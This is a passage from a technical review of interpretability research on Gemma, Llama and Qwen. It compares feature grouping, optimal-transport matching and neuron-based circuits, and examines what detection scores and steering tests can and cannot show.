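| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The fairest comparison is between groups of similar size, in the first three rows. The automatic groups do clearly better there on the feature test, but that test favours them because it uses the same descriptions from which GPT-5 mini formed its groups. On the text test, which uses the original excerpts, they do as well as the other groups.

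The wrong options in the feature test may also put human groups at a disadvantage. They come from ungrouped features in the same graph, and annotators left most features ungrouped. If an annotator grouped five Texas features and left out ten other Texas features, some of the "wrong" options would fit the description too. This could also explain why the automatic score stayed between 81% and 83% as the number of features shown to GPT-5 mini rose from 50 to 200, then jumped to 93% when it sorted them all. Once it had sorted them all, the only ungrouped features were ones it had rejected.

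GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions, formed the groups and judged them, so Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the automatic groups made from all features still led on the feature test, 84.9% to 58.3%, but human groups were slightly ahead on the text test, 72.0% to 70.9%.

### Finding the intermediate state or country

A group can pass these tests without being useful, so Patel and colleagues also checked whether the pipeline finds a concept that should be there. They wrote 100 two-step prompts like the one about Dallas, 50 with a US state as the intermediate concept and 50 with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. Of the other three graphs, two contained suitable features that the pipeline did not group, and one contained no such features after pruning.

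GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can link Dallas to Texas without using the features, so it might name a group "Texas" even when the features don't support one. The instructions forbid this, and the model did not invent a group for the graph that had no suitable features, but one graph is a very small test. A better test would give the model the Dallas prompt with features from the Oakland graph and check whether it still produces a "Texas" group.

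Steering gives some causal evidence for these groups. Whether or not Gemma had answered a prompt correctly, setting the intermediate group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. These changes are much gentler than the 20-fold amplification in probe prompting's swap tests. However, Patel and colleagues report no comparison with other groups of the same size, and, as with the earlier interventions on whole groups, a few strong features could be responsible for the effect.

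The pipeline can be run on enough texts to search for unexpected mechanisms. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another language model rate them, and read the ten most promising, two of which seemed interesting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and several groups concerned rivers, although the text mentions no water. Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", and the researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so river features would help predict "Fork" even without a plan. Suppressing the river groups and checking both "Fork" and the words after it would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not try this.

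### Labels that are too coarse for arithmetic

Addition is a harder case because the useful groups aren't topics. Earlier circuit research found that language models add along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, such as "114+405=", and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names referred to surface tokens, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29% referred to outputting a number. Only 12, or less than 1%, referred to a step in the arithmetic.

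The detection scores did not reflect this failure. On 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, but not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

The problem probably begins with the descriptions, and no later grouping step can recover a distinction they have lost. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so a feature that helps with addition may have excerpts about years or prices. One group in the published examples was named "year digits". The labelling mistakes Ameisen and colleagues found in their own addition features also came from relying on ordinary text.

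### Features as weighted sets of contexts

The distance-based method skips the descriptions. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each feature by the contexts on which it fires most strongly, up to 500 of them in their matching experiments. Each context $t$ gets a weight equal to its share of the feature's total activation over these contexts:

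$$w_{i,t} = \frac{a_i(t)}{\sum_{s} a_i(s)}$$

Doubling all of a feature's activations leaves the weights unchanged, which is useful because activations can be much larger in one layer than in another.

The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_{i,p}, \;\; \sum_p \pi_{pq} = w_{j,q}$$

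Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, $z_p$ is the vector that represents context $p$, and $c$ is the distance between two vectors. The two conditions ensure that all of feature $i$'s weight is moved and that the weight arriving at each context equals feature $j$'s weight there. This is an optimal transport problem.

For example, suppose two contexts lie on a line at positions 0 and 4. Feature A fires at strength 3 on the first and strength 1 on the second, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Feature B fires equally on both, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The most efficient way to turn A's weights into B's is to move 0.25 from position 0 to position 4, which gives a transport distance of 0.25 × 4 = 1.

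Another feature, C, fires only on a context at position 2. The average position of B's contexts is also 2, so a method that compares averages would treat B and C as identical. But the transport cost between them is 2, because all of B's weight has to move by 2. Cao and colleagues therefore keep the whole set of contexts instead of averaging it.

Two features are close if they fire on tokens that the model represents similarly, even if the tokens are different. Features for "the" in algebra and "the" in topology could therefore end up in one group although they never fire together, which is useful for grouping features that split from the same broader feature. But features for "north" and "south" would probably be grouped too, so a small distance doesn't justify merging features.

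### A shared space for all layers

The vectors $z$ have to be comparable for features from different layers. Cao and colleagues achieve this by joining the model's activation vectors from every layer into one long vector for each token:

$$z_t = \big(x_t^{(1)}, x_t^{(2)}, \dots, x_t^{(L)}\big)$$

For Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers of 2,304 numbers each, this vector has 59,904 numbers. A feature's layer determines which tokens it selects and how much each one counts, but a token's vector is the same for features from every layer. An early and a late feature for Copenhagen that fire on the same tokens in the same proportions are therefore at distance zero. Later layers may count for more in this space unless the activation vectors are rescaled first, because these vectors often grow from layer to layer.

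Cao and colleagues form supernodes with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every feature in its own group and keeps joining the closest groups until it reaches a number of groups that the researcher has to choose. Every feature ends up in a group, even if it fits none of them well.

They also derive a rule for identifying features that should stay ungrouped. If each group has a centre $\xi_k$, the average distance from a feature's contexts to that centre is

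$$Q_k = \sum_t w_{i,t}\, \lVert z_t - \xi_k \rVert$$

The feature belongs to the group with the smallest $Q_k$, and its margin is the gap between the smallest and second smallest values. If a feature is at an average distance of 3 from the "Texas" centre and 4 from the "capital" centre, its margin is 1. The contexts are only a sample of all the text on which the feature could fire. Cao and colleagues prove that sampling can't change the assignment if the transport distance between the sampled and true sets of contexts is less than half the margin, which is 0.5 in this example. Sampling error then changes each average by less than 0.5, too little to reverse their order.

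The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows the true set of contexts and the number of samples needed can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. If the contexts vary in ten dimensions, halving the margin multiplies the required sample by about 1,000. Cao and colleagues checked the rule only on artificial data, using points on a line with two centres, and their clustering of real circuits does not use it. The rule also covers only sampling error, so a feature could have a large margin in a group that corresponds to nothing in the model.

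### How recognisable the compressed circuits are

Cao and colleagues tested the groups on 200 circuits for each of Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They divided circuits of 50 features into 5 groups and circuits of 200 features into 20. A language model wrote a caption for each group from three of its members. The model then had to pick out three other members of the group from six features, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

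| Grouping method | Gemma, 50 | GPT-2, 50 | Gemma, 200 | GPT-2, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Average of each feature's contexts | 0.564 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.710 |
| Cosine similarity of decoder vectors | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| Distance between scaled decoder vectors | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| Language model | 0.582 | 0.654 | – | – |
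| Influence of one feature on another | 0.503 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.654 |

Optimal transport had the highest score in three of the four columns. On GPT-2 circuits with 50 features, cosine similarity did just as well, scoring 0.6895 to optimal transport's 0.6883. This is probably because the GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream, which carries information between layers in much the same form, so decoder vectors from nearby layers are comparable. Cosine similarity did much worse with the Gemma dictionaries, which describe the outputs of separate MLP layers.

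The language model came second on the smaller Gemma circuits, and its 90% confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the top method. Its task was harder than GPT-5 mini's in the three-pass pipeline, because it had to sort all the features into exactly five groups. The larger circuits did not fit into its context window.

The last row measures how strongly one feature's activation affects another's. It scored lowest on both sizes of Gemma circuit, but a group can only do well on this test if its members fire in similar text. A "Dallas" feature that activates a "Texas" feature is important to the circuit, but a judge who reads captions has little reason to group them.

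Cao and colleagues also looked for features that their method groups together in many circuits of the same kind. In circuits that continue numbered lists, they found one group for opening brackets and another for continuing a sequence, which includes a feature that fires on "03" when "02" came earlier. They take this repeated grouping as evidence that the members of each group have the same function. But the distance between two features is calculated from a fixed set of contexts, so it is the same in every circuit. Two close features will usually share a group wherever both appear, and their repeated pairing adds little new evidence about their function.

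### Matching features for digit addition

Arithmetic provides a stricter test because researchers can record exactly when a feature fires. Cao and colleagues measured each feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign on all 100 sums of two single digits, and plotted the results as a ten-by-ten grid. A feature for "the first number is 5" appears as one active row. They kept the features that fired on 5 to 50 of the sums.

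Each method then chose the feature most similar to each target feature. Ten volunteers compared the grids for 100 targets without knowing which method had made each choice. They marked every valid match and the best one. Optimal transport did substantially better than cosine similarity, scaled decoder distance and a language model.

The result shows that the contexts in which arithmetic features fire can distinguish features that general descriptions blur together. It also suggests that a lack of specific arithmetic features in Gemma did not cause Patel and colleagues' coarse labels, although the two studies used different dictionaries. But the test favoured optimal transport over methods based on decoder vectors, because the volunteers judged features by when they fire, which is also what optimal transport compares. The test covered pairs of features within one layer rather than groups,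 and it did not measure how changing a feature affects the sum.

### Similar contexts, different effects

The distance between contexts does not depend on what a feature adds to the model's activations. Two features with the same contexts and weights have a distance of zero even if their decoder vectors point in opposite directions. *ADAG* (2026) reports that features with similar inputs often do have opposing effects on the output. It would also be hard to use context to separate the two "green" features Anthropic described, only one of which affected the answer about grass.

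A feature's effect on the output can also differ in less obvious ways from the contexts where it fires. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that fires on "on" and certain verbs, and mainly produces phrases such as "based on".

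Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how common this problem is by amplifying a feature and having the model generate text. A judge then read the feature's description and had to pick the resulting text over texts from two other features. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time when descriptions were based on the inputs that activate a feature, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions based on the tokens that a feature's direction promotes raised this to 56%, and combining both gave the best results. GPT-5 mini is given both when it describes a feature, so its groups should be less affected by this problem than groups based on optimal transport.

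### Labels that fit too many features

A description can be accurate and still fit many different features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, across 18 layers, and 82.1% of the 722 features shared a label with at least one other. The annotators' notes record differences that the label omits. For example, some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, and others predict verb forms such as "are".

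Shared labels are less of a problem for grouping features than for identifying single ones, because one concept may have features in many layers. But they make it risky to merge the members of a group. McCann proposes a stricter test of descriptions that uses text on which one feature fires and a similar feature does not. If a judge can't use a description to match the text to the right feature, the description has not captured what distinguishes the two. Within a supernode, this test would show which members fire in different contexts, but not whether they have different effects.

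### What a detection score can establish

Even a good score for single features does not show that the dictionary found something the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries. One version let each decoder vector turn by up to 37 degrees, so the dictionaries were not entirely random, but the small gap still makes the score weak evidence that a feature's direction comes from the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained models and models with random weights, consistent with the random GPT-2 result mentioned earlier.

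The test items can also reveal the answer. In one common test, a judge reads a description and decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results for 500 GPT-2 features. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. The rule's exact score depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked.

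This shortcut probably doesn't affect the text test for groups, because right and wrong excerpts both show a feature firing strongly. But Chen's broader advice to report each score next to the best score possible without the description still applies. Patel and colleagues come close by testing random groups, which scored 22% on the feature test instead of 10%, probably because each group's description was written from all its members, including the one the judge had to find. Cao and colleagues avoid this leak by writing the caption from some members and testing it on others, but they give no score for random groups.

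High detection scores therefore support using a group as a readable summary of a graph, but not merging its members. They also can't show whether the overlap comes from the model or the dictionary. For example, if a dictionary splits one Texas feature into twenty, all twenty will have similar contexts and form an easily recognised group.

### Causal tests of the groups

The steering test on two-step questions is the only causal evidence for groups in either study. Patel and colleagues did not intervene on the groups in the 15 human-annotated graphs, the Wikipedia graphs or the addition graphs. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on any group. They found groups in the Dallas circuit that resemble the human ones, including some about government and US courts, but did not test whether "Austin" depends on them.

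The researchers ran one functional test on matched pairs of features, replacing features in one layer with their closest matches from another and measuring how well the model still predicted text. For neighbouring layers of Gemma, a language model judged 58.6% of the optimal transport matches to be similar, compared with 20.4% of the cosine matches. Yet the prediction losses were almost identical, at 2.7478 and 2.7477 respectively. The researchers see these results as evidence that the matched features have similar functions, but the test can't support that because it barely separates good matches from poor ones. The replaced features may have had too little effect on Gemma's predictions to reveal a difference.

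Researchers could do a basic check on groups made from descriptions or contexts without new experiments on the model, because an attribution graph already contains the sign and size of each feature's estimated effect on later features and on the output. For each group, they could report how many pairs of features have opposing effects, as ADAG does for its own groups. They should split any group with many such pairs before steering it. For the remaining groups, repeating the steering test with random groups of the same size from the same layers would show whether the effect depends on the features' meaning.

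## Circuits built from neurons instead of dictionary features

If twenty features in a circuit all concern Texas, either the model uses many parts to represent Texas or the dictionary has split one part into twenty. Neurons help distinguish these explanations because they are part of the model itself. If a circuit built from neurons also needs grouping, the dictionary's size, training objective or random initialization can't be the reason.

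In the MLP layers of recent models such as Llama 3, neuron $i$ has the activation

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are learned weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative numbers, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron then adds $h_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed output vector. A neuron therefore has an activation and a direction, as a dictionary feature does. But its activation can be negative, in which case it subtracts its output vector, so researchers often describe the two signs (or poles) separately.

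### Small circuits for verb agreement

Earlier comparisons of neurons with features used the coordinates of the layer's output, $\sum_i h_i w_i$, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the neurons' activations $h_i$ instead. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is".

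For each of four sentence patterns, they estimated every node's effect on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts and kept the nodes with the largest effects. They then set all other nodes to their average activations and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{no nodes kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no nodes kept})}$$

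If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with no nodes kept and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features when effects were estimated with Integrated Gradients, a common method that averages gradients over several steps between two prompts. RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts and needs one gradient calculation instead of ten, closed the gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

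The Llama SAEs all came from one public collection and had the same width, so another dictionary might give smaller circuits. Still, the result shows that a circuit can be small without a dictionary. Such a circuit can be unreadable, though, since reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges between neurons.

### Texas without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely answers. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand:

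| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of what members respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | "Capital" in English; "capital" in many languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | "State" in English; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 | Phrases that include "capital" |
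| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 | Words ending in "un" |

Some of the overlap that makes feature graphs hard to read also exists among neurons. The model has both an English "capital" neuron and a multilingual one, and neurons for the same concept in layers far apart. Grouping these neurons makes sense for this prompt, but merging them would not, because no neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas.

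The groups match those that earlier researchers found in another model with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues call this match striking, but they knew the earlier groups and chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so some agreement was likely. Interventions are better evidence. Multiplying a whole group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "State". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced capitals of other states.

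A single neuron could also have a large effect. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state. The number of units in a group is therefore a poor guide to how much each one matters.

This account left out the remaining 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to read, and that researchers need a principled way to cluster them. Their later pipeline, ADAG, attempts to provide one.

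### Neurons and transcoder features on the same prompts

Patel and colleagues ran their language-model grouping method on both neurons and dictionary features, using Gemma 2 2B and their 100 questions about capitals. They collected example texts for neurons from the same corpus that Gemma Scope uses for its features, with the same context length and amount of text. They also wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations.

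| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Units placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

The researchers take the lower share as a sign that many neurons have no clear concept. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven. They kept about 150 neurons per graph to get similar numbers of grouped units, and the additional neurons have less influence on the answer. The method also leaves out units that seem irrelevant to the prompt, even when their meaning is clear.

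Two of the neuron graphs lacked groups for specific places. The graph for the state containing Burlington had no "Vermont" group, though the transcoder graph did, and the graph for Wilmington, in Delaware, had no groups for nearby Philadelphia and New Jersey. This may be because the model spreads "Vermont" over many weak neurons that each fall below the cutoff, while a dictionary could collect their joint contribution in one feature. One could test this by restoring the pruned neurons and measuring their combined contribution along the transcoder's "Vermont" direction.

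### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had given up on neurons too early. It reexamines a well-known circuit in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers, including Cammarata, had concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

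Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car and large ones had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that a larger network is a different model, while a larger dictionary describes the same model.

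Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have developed through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two concepts have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts don't overlap.

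In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one concept or three. Feature splitting raises the same question for dictionary features.

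*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

They then traced which earlier units drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, but some had several. For instance, a Colorado neuron also had a rare mode for tornadoes. So grouping neurons into concepts may require dividing a single neuron between two concepts as well as joining several neurons under one.

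AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison passages were random text, which is an easier test than passages that activate a closely related neuron. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. This is better evidence because it depends on what the neuron does in the model.

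### One fact, many related neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

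They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a vector from a middle layer into words using gradients averaged over many positions in text. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the widespread mixing of concepts that Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe in *NeuronScope*, because the percentage counts cases rather than neurons, and it concerns what neurons output, while *NeuronScope* concerns what they respond to. The lens could also miss a concept, as noisy gradients from some positions can spoil its readings, which Anthropic reported in October 2026.

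Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If this holds generally, comparing the directions of output vectors could help identify neurons in different layers that add the same concept.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted. This suggests grouping the neurons as related contributors to a fact rather than as copies of one "true" neuron.

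### How sparse neurons are

Published replies to Goodfire have mostly questioned how far its results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

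| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, while the neurons in the table have to preserve the model's predictions in general. The numbers also show that a low percentage of active neurons doesn't by itself make a large model readable.

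Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share kept to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% when all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai has not tested whether this is also true of Goodfire's model. It plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

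The choice of text also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text might fail on unusual text, and unusual behaviour is often what researchers most want to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

### Whether duplicate features copy neurons

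A dictionary can have more or fewer "Texas" features than the model has "Texas" neurons, so the number of neurons doesn't by itself explain the number of features.

Suppose three neurons in one layer always fire together at strength 1, and their output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A transcoder can reproduce their sum with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the L1 penalty from 3 to about 1.73.

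A neuron might add "John" both in texts about software and in texts about the Bible. A dictionary might learn one feature for "John" with software and another for "John" with the Bible, which would divide the neuron's contribution between two similar features. If each feature combines the "John" direction with an equally strong direction for its context, and all three directions are mutually perpendicular, the two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5.

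A transcoder is trained only on a layer's input and output, which don't show which neurons produced the output. Near-duplicate features could be faithful copies of neurons only if the layer had neurons that fire on almost the same inputs and have almost the same output vector. Neurons with merely related meanings don't meet this condition. The two "Texas" neurons in Llama can't explain duplicates within a dictionary for one layer, because they are 15 layers apart.

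One could test this directly by counting such pairs of neurons in a layer and comparing them with the near-duplicate pairs of features in several transcoders trained on that layer. If the number of duplicate features changed with the transcoder's size or seed, the neurons could not explain the change, because they would be the same each time. Paulo and Belrose found low agreement between seeds, which is a reason to expect such a change.

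### Where dictionaries are still useful

Neurons exist only inside MLP layers. The residual stream has no comparable units, because no nonlinear function acts on each of its coordinates separately and gives it a distinct role. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to hold many concepts in overlapping directions even if MLP neurons don't. One reason is that the residual stream has more need for compression, and another is that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, even without overlap in MLP neurons, researchers would still need to find directions in the residual stream, where they found the circles for days and months.

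Neurons are not always the better unit in older networks either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image model AlexNet, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. Cammarata's argument about architecture might account for this, but it also means that the use of neurons has to be justified separately for each model.

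The choice also depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no extra training, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved its focus from complete explanations of models to nearer-term safety work, giving priority to practical uses like these (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).
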